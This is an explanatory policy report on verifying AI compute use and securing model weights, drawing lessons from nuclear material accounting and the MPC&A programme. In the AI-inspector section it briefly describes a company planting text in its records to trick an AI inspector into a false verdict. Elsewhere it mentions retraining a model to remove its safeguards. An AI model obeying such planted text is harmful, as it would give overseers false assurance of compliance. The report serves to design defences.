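Nuclear material accounting gets weaker as plants get bigger, because measurement errors grow with the amount of material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A plant that processes 8,000 kilograms a year with an error of 1% would typically be off by 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth. Inspectors at large plants therefore also rely on seals and cameras.

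### Why a stolen copy leaves no gap

The same formula can miss a theft of model weights. For example, a company might start the month with six copies of a model, make two more, delete one and find seven at the end. Six plus two, minus one, minus seven is zero, so the books balance. If a thief copied the model halfway through the month, the company would still find seven copies and the books would still balance. Better measurement wouldn't help, because the count is already exact.

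The balance can still catch the company's own mistakes. If a search finds eight copies, the formula gives minus one, which means somebody made a copy without recording it. Nuclear accountants worry most about a shortfall, but for model weights a surplus is the more useful warning, because the extra copy may be on a poorly protected machine.

The formula works much better for chips, which a thief has to remove from the building. Suppose a site starts with 100,000 chips, receives 5,000, sends 2,000 away for repair or disposal, and then counts 102,960, which is 40 fewer than it should have. Each chip has a serial number, so the company can find out which 40 are missing and who last handled them. Measurement error can't explain the gap, although a clerk's mistake might.

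### What a site can count

A chip can be in the right place and still do undeclared work, so the accounts have to cover more than equipment.

| Item | How to count it | What the count can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Match serial numbers with purchase and repair records | Chips that have left, or arrived undeclared | What each chip is computing |
| Computing time | Compare the hours in the job records with the hours available | Hours that nobody can explain | Work recorded under a false description |
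| Copies of weights | Search storage for files that match the model's digital fingerprint | Forgotten or unrecorded copies | Altered copies, and any copy outside the site |
| Access events | Count logins and approvals on the systems that hold weights | Access without approval or at odd hours | Misuse by someone who has approval |
| Data leaving the site | Put a meter on every outgoing connection | Transfers that the records don't explain | Slow theft within normal traffic, and disks that someone carries out |

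*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which data-centre operators keep a register of the jobs they run. The operators then show that these jobs used enough of the available chip-hours to leave too few for a large training run.

For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If recorded jobs used 6.5 million and chips were idle or broken for another 500,000, then 200,000 are unexplained. At an assumed 400 trillion useful calculations per chip per second, that is enough for about 3 × 10²³ calculations. This is 3% of 10²⁵, the training threshold in Anthropic's proposed law, so nobody could have trained a frontier model with the unexplained chip-hours. They might be more than enough to retrain an existing model to remove its safeguards.

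A company can also show that its chips can't carry out a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing the chips into small groups and restricting the connections between groups, so that they can't share the results of training quickly enough to work as one machine. This might suit a site that only runs finished models, but a company that wanted to train models there would have to refuse the restriction.

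### Checking racks at random

Inspectors don't have time to open every rack in a large data centre, but they can detect misdeclared racks by checking a random sample. Suppose a company lists 10,000 server racks and has misdeclared 1% of them, or 100, perhaps by putting in more chips than it reported. If an inspector picks 300 racks at random, each has a 99% chance of being correctly declared, so the chance that all 300 are correct is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one misdeclared rack. At ten minutes a rack, two teams could inspect the sample in a little over three working days.

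The result assumes that the list is complete, that the inspector always recognises a misdeclared rack, and that the company can't correct one between the draw and the check. It also depends on how many racks are misdeclared.

| Illustrative case, with 300 racks checked | Chance of finding at least one misdeclared rack |
|---|---|
| 100 misdeclared racks, all assumptions hold | 95% |
| The inspector recognises only half of the misdeclared racks | 78% |
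| Only 10 racks are misdeclared | 26% |
| The company corrects every selected rack before the check | 0% |
| The misdeclared racks are not on the list | 0% |

The last case is the most worrying, because a larger sample wouldn't help. Inspectors should walk the whole building to look for unlisted racks and compare the list with purchase records and the electricity supply. They could address the case above it by announcing the selected racks only once they are in the hall.

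The right sample size depends on what someone could do with the hidden racks. At the speed assumed earlier, 100 racks of 72 chips each could perform 10²⁵ calculations in about 40 days, while ten racks would take more than a year. A sample of 300 racks is reasonable for an official whose main worry is a secret training run. An official who also worries about a few racks running a stolen model would have to check about 2,600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten hidden racks, and might do better to spend the money on another method.

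### Limiting and recording what leaves

Counting outgoing data is more useful if the company also limits how much can be sent. If a site can send out no more than 5 gigabytes a day, stealing a 2-terabyte (2,000-gigabyte) file would take 400 days. The 10 megabits per second in the earlier examples lets through 108 gigabytes a day.

The 400-day estimate holds only if the cap covers every route out of the building, including the management network. A technician who carries the file out on a disk needs only one day. If the thief could shrink the file to a quarter of its original size without ruining the model, the time would fall to 100 days, and to 25 if four sites also held copies, each with its own allowance. The estimate also treats the full 5 gigabytes as available to the thief, although the site's ordinary traffic would use part of it.

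A cap as tight as 5 gigabytes a day won't suit every site. At about four bytes per token, it allows roughly 1.25 billion tokens of text a day, which may be ample for a research site but too little for one that serves millions of customers. The cap also does almost nothing to protect a training method that fits in a short message.

A meter shows how much data left a data centre but not what the data was. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a tap on every wire that carries information into or out of the centre. Each tap would calculate a digital fingerprint of the passing data, and the company would keep the data itself. An auditor could later pick a fingerprint and require the company to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

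Cankaya and colleagues' proposal is still a design, and it would cover only wires that have taps. But it would work well with a cap on outgoing data. A site limited to 5 gigabytes a day would have to store less than 2 terabytes a year, so the company couldn't reasonably complain about the cost.

### Reports from the chip

A company could falsify its job records by describing a secret training run as customer service, and an inspector looking at the racks would see no difference. Fist and colleagues list four ways to check what chips are doing without exposing the company's secrets, but judged in August 2026 that none was mature.

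One approach is to have the chip itself report what it is running. A chip can contain a secret key and use it to sign a statement about its software, and the company can't forge that statement without the key. Some AI chips already do this in a limited way as part of confidential computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more ambitious version, in which chips would issue receipts for their work. The hardware would combine many detailed receipts into one general statement, for instance that a job involved no training, and only that statement would leave the site.

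There seem to be no published tests from 2025 or 2026 of such receipts against an operator who is trying to cheat. The closest evidence comes from software that infers the type of work from a chip's own readings, such as its power use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that Rahman and Tajdari tested this approach on nine types of chip in 2026 and identified the work correctly 98% of the time. When the operator disguised the training in a way that was new to the software, detection fell as low as 43%.

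A more basic weakness of chip reports is that the operator physically controls the chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write that the tamper-resistant hardware and trustworthy monitoring software this approach needs do not exist yet. Accurate receipts could also mislead. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of an operator who smuggles in the results of undeclared computing by labelling them as training data. For now, a signed report is good evidence of which software a machine started with, but much weaker evidence of everything a site has computed.

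### Measuring electricity

A meter on the power cable lets an inspector look for signs of training without trusting the chips or seeing any data or code. Training usually draws more power than running a finished model, with large peaks as thousands of chips work in step.

Kimpson describes two ways to do this. In one, the inspector collects examples of training and other work and teaches software to tell them apart. Gargiulo and Kulp used this method in 2026 by measuring the current a chip drew, and their software was 97% accurate on types of model it had not seen. Some disguises cut its detection rate to between 48% and 88%, but an additional test raised it to at least 98%.

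Kimpson tested the other method, which needs no examples of forbidden work. The inspector records the chip's current during permitted work, and software flags any current that looks different. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip sat idle, ran a model, trained one openly, or trained one under five kinds of disguise. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, even when the training was disguised.

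Kimpson also ran the software as a continuous monitor on a separate day. It detected all 188 episodes of training deliberately hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

These results are impressive, but the experiment was small. It used one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters, and the disguises were not tuned to beat this detector, as a determined cheat's would be. At a site with 100,000 chips, each with its own monitor and the same false-alarm rate, there would be more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The false-alarm rate is a rough estimate because it is based on a single alarm, but a practical system would have to combine readings from many chips before calling an inspector.

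The recording of permitted work is the weak point. If it leaves out some of that work, the monitor raises false alarms. When Kimpson left out idle periods, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. False alarms are a nuisance, but the inspector can see that something is wrong. If the company secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can miss later training. The inspector can expose some bad recordings, but not all, by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. Inspectors should therefore control what the chip does while they make the recording.

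Kimpson and colleagues studied how much undeclared computing could go undetected in power readings. The energy a calculation uses depends on how the chip performs it, so the same amount of electricity can support very different amounts of work. On NVIDIA's A100 chips, power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computing. In the worst case, the readings were consistent with more hidden work than the machine could have done by spending the whole period on its declared kind of work.

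The two findings are compatible because the first experiment looked for an unfamiliar pattern in the current, while the second study used only the total energy. A power meter may therefore work well for detecting that a chip is doing the wrong kind of work, but poorly for measuring how much work it has done.

### Re-running a sample of the work

An inspector can also repeat some of the declared work and check that the results match. For example, a company saves checkpoints during training, so the inspector could pick two at random, start from the earlier one, repeat the recorded steps and compare the outcome with the later one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests doing this in a data centre that both sides trust. The centre could run the comparison automatically and release only the result. Fist and colleagues compare the method to a tax audit, which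 deters cheating even though nobody checks every receipt.

The arithmetic is the same as for racks. If a company divides a month's work into 10,000 equal pieces and 1% of the records are false, re-running 300 pieces, or 3% of the work, would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. For the site in the earlier example, which used 6.5 million chip-hours, this would cost about $390,000 a month at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

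A company might try to invent a record that would pass the check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes several rules to make this harder. One is to account for all computing time, which leaves the company little for producing a fake. Another is to require the re-run to reproduce values that the chips or network taps securely logged during the original computation. A third is to require training code to follow the usual structure.

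Re-running declared work confirms that it took place, but not that the chips did nothing else, so it works best alongside other checks. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much computing could stay hidden from an inspector who has a power meter and can also re-run the declared work under known operating conditions. With this and their other restrictions at their strictest, the maximum fell to about 6% of the machine's capacity. Their measurements don't show that the same limit would hold for a whole site. If it did, a site with 10,000 chips could hide the equivalent of about 600 chips, which would need more than a year to perform 10²⁵ calculations. No 2025 or 2026 trial of re-running at a full-size site seems to be public.

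The method also has practical limits. Different chips can produce slightly different answers to the same calculation, so the comparison has to allow for small differences, and a company might be able to hide cheating within them. The trusted data centre would also receive parts of the company's models and data, so it would need at least as much protection as the sites it checked.

### An AI inspector that gives only a verdict

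The last method replaces the human inspector with an AI system. Both sides would agree on the system and the question it must answer. It would read the company's records inside the site, give a short answer such as "no breach found", and then have its memory wiped. An AI inspector might be able to read a thousand pages of research notes and judge whether a project matched its description. An ordinary program can't do that, though it can count copies made without two approvals, as in the earlier inspection example.

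An AI inspector would also solve a problem that managed access only reduces, which is that human inspectors leave with whatever they can remember. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* makes this point and says an AI agent could offer much stronger guarantees that only its conclusion gets out, though it presents this as a future possibility. There seem to be no published results from 2025 or 2026 for an AI inspector at a working AI site, so this is the least proven of the four methods.

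The main danger is that the company writes the documents the inspection system reads. Fist and colleagues warn that the company could plant text to trick the system into a false verdict, and they expect "a constant cat-and-mouse game" between such tricks and the defences against them. The two sides would also need to agree that neither had tampered with the system beforehand. Even short answers can leak secrets if there are enough of them, since 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish between more than a million possibilities. An agreement should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit their number.

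| Method | Stage in late 2026 | Sensible use in a funding programme now |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the chip | Limited versions in some chips already on sale | Confirm which software a sample of machines is running |
| Power measurement | Experiments on individual chips | Trial on a few racks, with no penalties based on the results |
| Re-running work | Designs, calculations and measurements on individual chips | Repeat short jobs that contain nothing secret |
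| AI inspector | Proposal | Research with invented records |

Fist and colleagues recommend using several methods and checking that their results agree, because a trick that defeats one may not defeat another. They also note that a government may already be able to enforce rules on its own companies without this technology, by threatening legal action. The new methods matter most for agreements between countries that don't trust each other. An American official with a grant to protect a site in Texas can start with serial numbers, access logs and random checks.

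### Who would pay

A company needs an inventory of its chips for its own purposes, so it should pay for one. Random checks are a form of inspection, so the reasons for public or pooled funding of inspectors apply to them too. Research on the newer methods is harder to fund because the tools have almost no customers yet.

In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton estimated in August 2026 that the world had spent less than £15 million on technical research into verification for international agreements, and that about 15 engineers worked on it full time. He runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that develops these tools and hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment, and he acknowledges a commercial interest. Fist and colleagues give a higher figure, barely 50 people worldwide, which they describe as optimistic.

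To speed up the work, Fist and colleagues propose an AI Verification Consortium that CAISI would lead jointly with industry. It would decide what the tools have to prove and by when, give grants to technical teams, and pool money from companies, charities and the government. Charities could set it up alone, but Fist and colleagues think government involvement will probably be crucial, because leading companies may not work together closely without it and officials know best what an international agreement would need to verify.

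The consortium's most expensive early task would be giving researchers chips to experiment on. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack system more than $3 million. An ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions, more than CAISI's budget for fiscal 2026. Fist and colleagues therefore want AI and cloud companies to donate hardware. Donations would save public money, but the companies would then help build tools that might later be used to check them, so someone independent should decide whether the tools work.

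Fist and colleagues also propose two kinds of prize. Small prizes would reward anyone who solves a well-defined problem, such as identifying a type of work from power readings. A larger contest would give each team a small cluster and a set of mock agreements about how to use it. Teams could win money by breaking an agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. This would test the tools against people with a reason to defeat them, which Kimpson's experiment didn't do. A 2010 law already allows federal agencies to run prize competitions and private organisations to fund them.

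The consortium would then coordinate a pilot data centre that uses all the tools together, and American intelligence agencies would try to evade them. Separately, DARPA would pay for complete prototypes and the National Science Foundation (NSF) for the underlying science. As a precedent, Fist and colleagues cite Project Vela, in which DARPA's predecessor developed ways to check that the Soviet Union was complying with the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests.

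Neither the American nor the British government appears to have announced an award specifically for checking how AI chips are used. In June 2026 DARPA (2026) described AI Forge, a research programme that it developed with the NSF and runs in close collaboration with CAISI. The programme aims to make AI secure, more reliable and easier for its operators to understand. Some of that research may help with verification, but it would be wrong to count the programme's budget as verification funding.

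Britain is spending more on related work. In October 2026 the government promised its AI Security Institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The article doesn't mention checking computation. The research agency ARIA funds formal verification teams through its Safeguarded AI programme, listed in ARIA's *Funded projects*, but proving how a program behaves is a different task from finding out what a data centre has been running. The British research programme on protecting model weights is more relevant because it covers hardware that can prove what it is running, but it was not a funding competition.

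tomsmilton wants the AI Security Institute to start a verification team and give out early grants, and argues that even £10 million would put Britain in the lead. The institute could begin at almost no cost by reviewing existing projects, including the pilot that Amodo is building in Sheffield. The article also suggests using British data centres for mock inspections, as the government did at its own sensitive weapons sites around 1990 to find out whether inspectors could confirm compliance without learning secrets.

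## Checking results and keeping security in place after funding ends

An acceptance test shows only that new equipment works on the day of handover. Cameras break and staff leave, so a government has to keep checking after it stops paying, and settle beforehand who will pay for repairs. The fullest public record of a state attempting this at sites it didn't own comes from the MPC&A programme, which GAO was still examining in 2020.

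### How MPC&A worked

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Russia inherited about 600 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium. A bomb can be made with as little as 25 kilograms of the uranium, or even less plutonium. Soviet nuclear sites had relied on watching their workers closely and punishing them harshly, and that system was breaking down. The US Energy Department began working with Russia in 1993 and set up the Material Protection, Control and Accounting (MPC&A) program in 1995.

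These sites belonged to a foreign state, not companies, so the comparison with AI has limits. American officials couldn't take Russia to court, regulate its laboratories or send an inspector with a warrant. An AI company is easier to hold to a promise, but it may also go bankrupt, sell the site or move its models to another building.

The programme improved security at most buildings in two stages. Rapid upgrades took 6 to 12 months. Workers bricked up windows, fitted stronger doors and locks, and put seals on containers. Sites also began requiring two people to be present whenever anyone handled nuclear material. Comprehensive upgrades usually took another 18 to 24 months and added motion detectors, cameras, central alarm stations and computerised records. Buildings with less dangerous material might get only the rapid upgrades.

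Starting with bricks and locks made sense because they reduce risk quickly. But the officials who ran the programme considered employees the greatest threat, and most of the protection against employee theft came in the comprehensive stage.

### What "secured" meant

By the end of September 2006, the Energy Department had spent about $1.3 billion on nuclear material sites in Russia and other countries. It reported that it had "secured" 175 of the 210 buildings in its plan, or 83%. In its 2007 audit, GAO found that the department counted a building as secured once rapid upgrades were in place, and that 51 of the 175 still had unfinished upgrades. The other 124 buildings, or 59% of the plan, were complete.

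The department replied that rapid upgrades significantly reduced the risk of theft and that comprehensive work was under way at all 51 buildings. That may well be true, but a member of Congress who read "secured" would reasonably have assumed the work was finished. The count also included two nuclear power plants, one in Lithuania and one in Ukraine, that had never held material suitable for a bomb.

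The plan also left out two key sites where Russia assembled and dismantled warheads. The department believed they held hundreds of tonnes of weapons-usable material. In 2004 it showed senior Russian officials the equivalent American plant, in Texas, but Russia refused a visit in return and turned down an offer of help that didn't require access. Even a score of 210 out of 210 would not have covered a large share of the material. An AI programme could make the same mistake by reporting that all its sites had passed when a major developer had never joined.

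The department changed its measure in May 2007 to distinguish rapid from comprehensive upgrades. It also agreed to track whether sites could maintain their equipment, starting with 15 of them. GAO then closed both of its recommendations as implemented.

### Handing the cost to Russia

In 2002 Congress told the Energy Department to work towards a security system that Russia would support on its own by 1 January 2013. The department expected to spend about $438 million between 2007 and 2013 on helping sites in Russia and elsewhere prepare to manage without its help.

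The department finished its upgrades at one site in 1998 without a specific plan for maintaining them, and Russia kept American staff out from 1999 to 2002. When the staff returned, they found the equipment in severe disrepair, and fixing it cost about $800,000.

Money was another problem. A deputy head of Rosatom, the Russian nuclear agency, said in 2006 that Russia no longer needed American help. But officials at three of the four research institutes that the auditors visited worried about paying for maintenance. An AI company's head office could also promise money that never reaches the data centre's manager.

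Some problems were easy to overlook. Russian law required official certification of security equipment, and the Russian government might refuse to pay for the upkeep of uncertified equipment. At eight sites, American-funded instruments for measuring nuclear material had no certificate. The two American departments that paid for security at warhead sites also planned to stop in different years, the Pentagon in 2011 and the Energy Department in 2013.

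Russia's defence ministry had not agreed on how American staff could return to 44 permanent warhead storage sites after the work was done. GAO warned that without access, or an acceptable substitute, the United States could not tell whether Russia was maintaining what American taxpayers had paid for.

By 2010 it was clear that Russia would not be ready in time. The programme was still replacing equipment that had reached the end of its life and reworking upgrades at 15 naval warhead sites to fix weaknesses discovered later. Officials estimated that continuing after 2012 would cost roughly $150 million a year. Russia kept its security budgets secret, so GAO could not judge whether Russia was willing and able to take over. GAO suggested extending the deadline for a fixed period, after which Congress could reassess progress. Congress moved the deadline to 1 January 2018.

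Russia cut the programme short in December 2014, ending nearly all the cooperation after American sanctions over its actions in Ukraine. At one site, workers had not finished installing several kilometres of new fence, guard towers and sensors. Another lost a $1 million project to move its guards closer to the material and a $300,000 software update for its alarm station. Since fiscal 2015 Congress has largely barred the NNSA, which ran the programme, from funding new work in Russia.

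### What GAO could say in 2020

GAO reviewed records from 25 Russian sites and interviewed people who had worked on them. The interviewees said the upgrades had greatly improved security. American teams rated how well each site could maintain its systems. Between GAO's 2010 review and the last ratings, most of them from 2012 to 2014, the number of high ratings rose by about half and the number of low ones fell by about half.

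The teams that had done the work gave those ratings, and they had some reason to see progress. The ratings also measured how well a site could look after its equipment, not how well it could stop a thief. In their final reports, the teams raised concerns about slow guard forces, uncertain funding and weak testing.

The auditors couldn't calculate how much of the planned work was complete, because the NNSA's records had gaps. They also couldn't find out whether Russia had finished the fence or whether the cameras still worked. Some of the people they interviewed believed Russia was spending enough on security, while others doubted it. Outside experts thought the sites had probably kept up their defences against intruders but not against their own staff. These were informed guesses, because few Americans had visited since 2014 and Russia refused to let its officials talk to the auditors. The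 public report omits classified material, so the US government may know more than the report includes.

MPC&A probably made nuclear theft harder, but there is no public measure of how much. Twenty years of spending paid for a great deal of equipment but produced little lasting knowledge of whether the program worked.

### Choosing what to count

The Energy Department had trouble measuring progress well before the argument over "secured" buildings. According to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003), the department had finished work at only 14 of 133 buildings in Russia's nuclear weapons complex, and Russia was keeping it out of nearly three-quarters of them. The department defended its record by citing the number of contracts it had signed. GAO called this a poor measure because many contracts were small and some paid for things other than securing buildings.

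Spending was also a poor guide to progress. When the department couldn't get into the buildings, it spent more on maintenance, transport security and new regulations. This work was useful, but it kept total spending rising while the main job stalled.

| What officials counted | MPC&A example | What the number hid |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | $1.3 billion by 2006 | More than a third went on related work, such as transport and training |
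| Contracts signed | A recent increase, cited in 2003 | Many were small or had other purposes |
| Equipment bought | 367 cameras, with other equipment, bought in 2002 for Rosatom sites | Rosatom refused them, and they were still in storage years later |
| Buildings covered | 175 "secured" by 2006 | 51 had unfinished upgrades |

These numbers don't measure resistance to attack. A useful measure is how far the attacker described in the agreement gets. For the illustrative cap on outgoing data, officials could keep recording how quickly staff notice and stop a mock theft and how much data gets out, as in the acceptance test.

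Testers should run the same test before and after the upgrade. If they could take all of a two-terabyte dummy file beforehand but only 18 gigabytes afterwards, that would be direct evidence that the site's security had improved. Without the earlier test, a good result might only mean that the site was already well protected.

Officials also have to be honest about sites they haven't tested. In a hypothetical programme with ten sites, all ten might have signed agreements, while eight have working equipment, six have faced a mock theft and four have stopped it. A minister could truthfully claim 100%, 80% or 40% success. The annual report should give all four numbers and count the untested sites as unknown, which it can do without naming the sites that failed.

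### Audits, performance tests and simulated attacks

Each way of checking a site answers a different question, so a programme needs all of them.

| Check | What happens | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Officials compare invoices, serial numbers and repair records with what is on the site | The money bought the promised equipment, and somebody maintains it | Whether a thief could get past it |
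| Performance test | Engineers try one part, for instance by sending dummy data past the cap | That part worked under those conditions | Gaps between the parts, and routes that nobody tested |
| Simulated attack | A government team tries to steal a dummy file | The site stopped that team using those methods | Methods that the team didn't know or wasn't allowed to use |

Audits are cheap and can catch errors that no attack would reveal. In 2007, the auditors found that the "secured" count included the two power plants, even though Rosatom had barred the auditors from its sites. But an audit can confirm that a company has an alarm without showing that anyone would respond to it.

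Performance tests are quick enough to repeat often, which matters because one pass proves little. A site that catches a mock thief 80% of the time would still pass five independent tests in a row about one time in three. Changing the time of day, the machine and the size of the file makes a string of passes more convincing.

Simulated attacks test the equipment and the staff together, so they can reveal failures that an audit of security products cannot. In 2023 a team from CISA broke into a federal agency's network as an exercise, and the agency failed to notice for about five months.

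If the team gets the file out, the site has a weakness, but passing the test doesn't prove that the site meets SL5. A foreign intelligence service might still succeed where the team failed, because it could spend a year preparing or bribe an employee. Government hackers may also hold back their best methods to avoid revealing them. To make better use of a short test, officials can let the team start with an administrator's login, as in the acceptance test.

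The people being tested also have reasons to cheat. In 2003 guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee won four mock battles, although a computer model had predicted that they would lose at least two. The Energy Department's inspector general judged the results unreliable after finding that security staff had seen the attack plans beforehand. In 2004 the American nuclear power industry hired a company to play the attackers, even though the same company guarded nearly half of the industry's plants.

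At an AI site, only a few people should know the date of a test, and none of them should be people who would respond to the alarm. The government should choose the attacking team, whose members must not have designed or installed the defences. After the company fixes a weakness, the same team should try again.

### Preventing fraud

A site may fail a test because somebody took the money without doing the work. A contractor could bill for a better lock than the one it installed. A company could charge the same equipment to both a grant and a Pentagon contract, or photograph one device and claim to have bought two.

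GAO's *Ukraine* (2025) examines how the NNSA handled this danger after Russia's invasion in 2022. Congress gave the agency $161.3 million in extra money for nuclear security and safety. The agency had less than three months to commit the first part, began several new kinds of work, and often couldn't check deliveries in person because of the war. Despite these changes, it never assessed the risk of fraud across the whole effort. Officials said that the department's guidance didn't specify when to repeat such an assessment, and that contractors were responsible for managing fraud in most of the spending.

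The NNSA and its contractors did check individual contracts. On one contract for radiation detectors, the agency required proof of every purchase, however small, and a monthly comparison of actual and expected costs. The contractor supplying emergency generators visited the manufacturer first, then asked for photographs and certificates to confirm that the equipment had arrived and been installed properly. Other contractors recorded serial numbers. GAO thought these controls might be adequate but couldn't be sure, because nobody had first worked out where fraud was most likely.

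An AI programme should make that assessment before it pays anyone, and again if its budget rises sharply or it adds a new kind of work or new contractors. Officials could require each company to list every other source of public money for the same equipment, and could compare serial numbers across all the sites. They can usually visit an American data centre, so they have no good reason to rely on photographs alone.

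### Planning the handover early

The NNSA also wanted Ukrainian organisations to take over some of its work. It assessed whether they were ready, but it hadn't written down what still had to happen or how the assessments would affect the timing. Officials said they couldn't make firm plans because nobody knew when the war would end, and because the agencies they worked with under martial law would not be responsible in peacetime. GAO answered that a written plan could acknowledge an uncertain date and change with conditions. The Energy Department agreed and promised formal plans, where appropriate, by the end of September 2025.

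The agency's readiness questions are worth copying. For sites with radioactive material, it uses 38 yes-or-no questions, including whether someone is responsible for the security budget, whether the site tests its equipment and records repairs, and whether it has begun to pay costs that the programme used to cover. The last question is especially useful for an AI company, because current spending is better evidence that the company will keep paying for security than a promise to do so.

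Training can also continue after funding ends. The NNSA equipped and trained 19 Ukrainian teams to collect evidence after a nuclear incident, and taught Ukrainians to train others. The agency says Ukraine is now adding more collectors without direct American help. At an AI site, the government could train two instructors from each firm, who would then teach every new shift.

### A sustainment plan for an AI site

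Sustainment means operating, repairing and updating security measures after installation. It will be harder at an AI site than at a nuclear store, because the company may replace its chips and redesign its network within a few years. Attackers will also improve. The MPC&A program faced both problems, though they developed more slowly. In 2005 the Energy Department began studying whether its upgrades could withstand a larger group of attackers than it had planned for.

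The example of a $200 million upgrade left out the cost of replacing equipment. If $40 million of the equipment needs replacing after four years, the company would have to save $10 million a year on top of the $20 million running cost, bringing its annual cost to $30 million. If the company refuses to sign without help, the government could pay half of this annual cost in the first year and a quarter in the second, for a total of $22.5 million. MPC&A planned a similar gradual shift to Russian funding.

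The illustrative plan below assumes that the cloud company runs the site.

| Duty | Who is responsible | When | Illustrative yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the cap, answer alarms and repair faults | Cloud company's security manager | Every day, with critical repairs within 24 hours | $20 million, from the company |
| Save for replacements | Developer's finance chief | Every January, into a separate account | $10 million, from the company |
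| Control the doors and loading dock | Landlord's site manager | Every day, with entry logs sent to the developer each month | Part of the running costs |
| Test the cap and the alarm | Cloud company's engineers, with an inspector watching | Every three months | Part of the running costs |
| Simulate an attack | Government test team | Every year, and within 60 days of a major change | $2 million, from the government |
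| Audit spending and equipment | Funding agency's auditors | Every year | $300,000, from the government |
| Review the assumed attacker | Government programme manager | Every year, and after a serious new kind of attack | Existing staff |

The signed version should name a person and a deputy for each duty, and require a replacement within ten days if either leaves. A major change would include new chips, a new outside connection, or a new firm running the site. The company should run its own test before it moves real model weights onto new equipment, so the weights aren't left unprotected while the government's team prepares.

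The government has duties too, and its budget may be less reliable than the company's. Its share is $11.5 million over five years. It should ask Congress for money it can spend over the whole period, because otherwise a single bad budget could end the tests.

The right to return must last as long as the company's duty to keep the equipment running, even if the government made its last payment years earlier. Officials could also hold back $5 million of the grant until a final visit at the end of the fifth year, which would give most companies a reason to schedule it. In Russia, remote video let work continue at some buildings that American teams couldn't enter. At an AI site, a daily signal showing that the cap is switched on could help between visits, if inspectors occasionally check that the signal is genuine.

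### Sale, withdrawal and repayment

The agreement should also cover what happens if a party leaves. The terms below use the earlier repayment schedule, under which the amount owed on a $100 million grant falls by $20 million a year.

| Event | Illustrative terms |
|---|---|
| The company withdraws after two years | It repays $60 million and returns or destroys any secret government material. |
| The company moves its models elsewhere | It protects the new site equally well before the move, or repays the remaining amount. |
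| One of the firms sells its part of the site after three years | It gives 90 days' notice, and the buyer signs the agreement before the sale. Otherwise the company repays $40 million. |
| The company goes bankrupt | The agreement requires it to keep the weights protected, or delete them, until a buyer accepts the same duties. |
| The government withdraws early | It gives six months' notice and pays for work already ordered. The company keeps the equipment and repays nothing. |

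The terms for moving matter most at an AI site, because a company could maintain the cap on an old building while keeping its best models in a new one without a cap. The duty should apply wherever the model weights are kept. The bankruptcy terms are the least certain, because a court might not enforce them and the government might recover little of its money. Lawyers should agree with the company in advance on how the terms would work alongside bankruptcy law.

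A government can leave as suddenly as Russia did, such as after an election or a quarrel with the company over something else. The work should therefore proceed in stages that are each useful alone. A finished alarm with no cap gives some protection, while a half-finished alarm and a half-finished cap may give none. The company should receive the handover documents at the end of every stage so that it can carry on without the government's engineers. The government must keep protecting its survey of the site, whichever side leaves.

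### Early signs of failure

Security usually declines gradually. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant and reached the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. Investigators found that an important camera had been broken for about six months, and that guards had come to expect nothing serious because false alarms were so frequent. Someone reading the repair records could have noticed the decline before the break-in.

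At an AI site, officials should look for these signs:

- **Postponed visits.** The company delays an inspection twice, or keeps offering a different building.
- **No money for next year.** The security manager can't point to a budget line for repairs, or the replacement account is empty.
- **Missing people.** A named person has left, and nobody can say who now answers the alarm.
- **Permanent exceptions.** Engineers lifted the cap for one urgent transfer and never restored it.
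- **Slower repairs.** Faults that took two days to fix now take three weeks.
- **Ignored alarms.** The number of alarms rises while the number that staff investigate falls.
- **Unfamiliar equipment.** Inspectors find chips or cables that are not on the signed list.
- **Tests that are too easy.** The site always passes, but the team always uses the same method and arrives when everyone expects it.
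- **Reports about spending.** The programme's annual report gives the money spent and the sites covered but no longer gives any test results.

Any of these may have an innocent explanation, so officials should visit within two weeks and ask for a repair date before demanding any money back. If the company misses that date, officials should run the mock theft again to find out how much protection is left.
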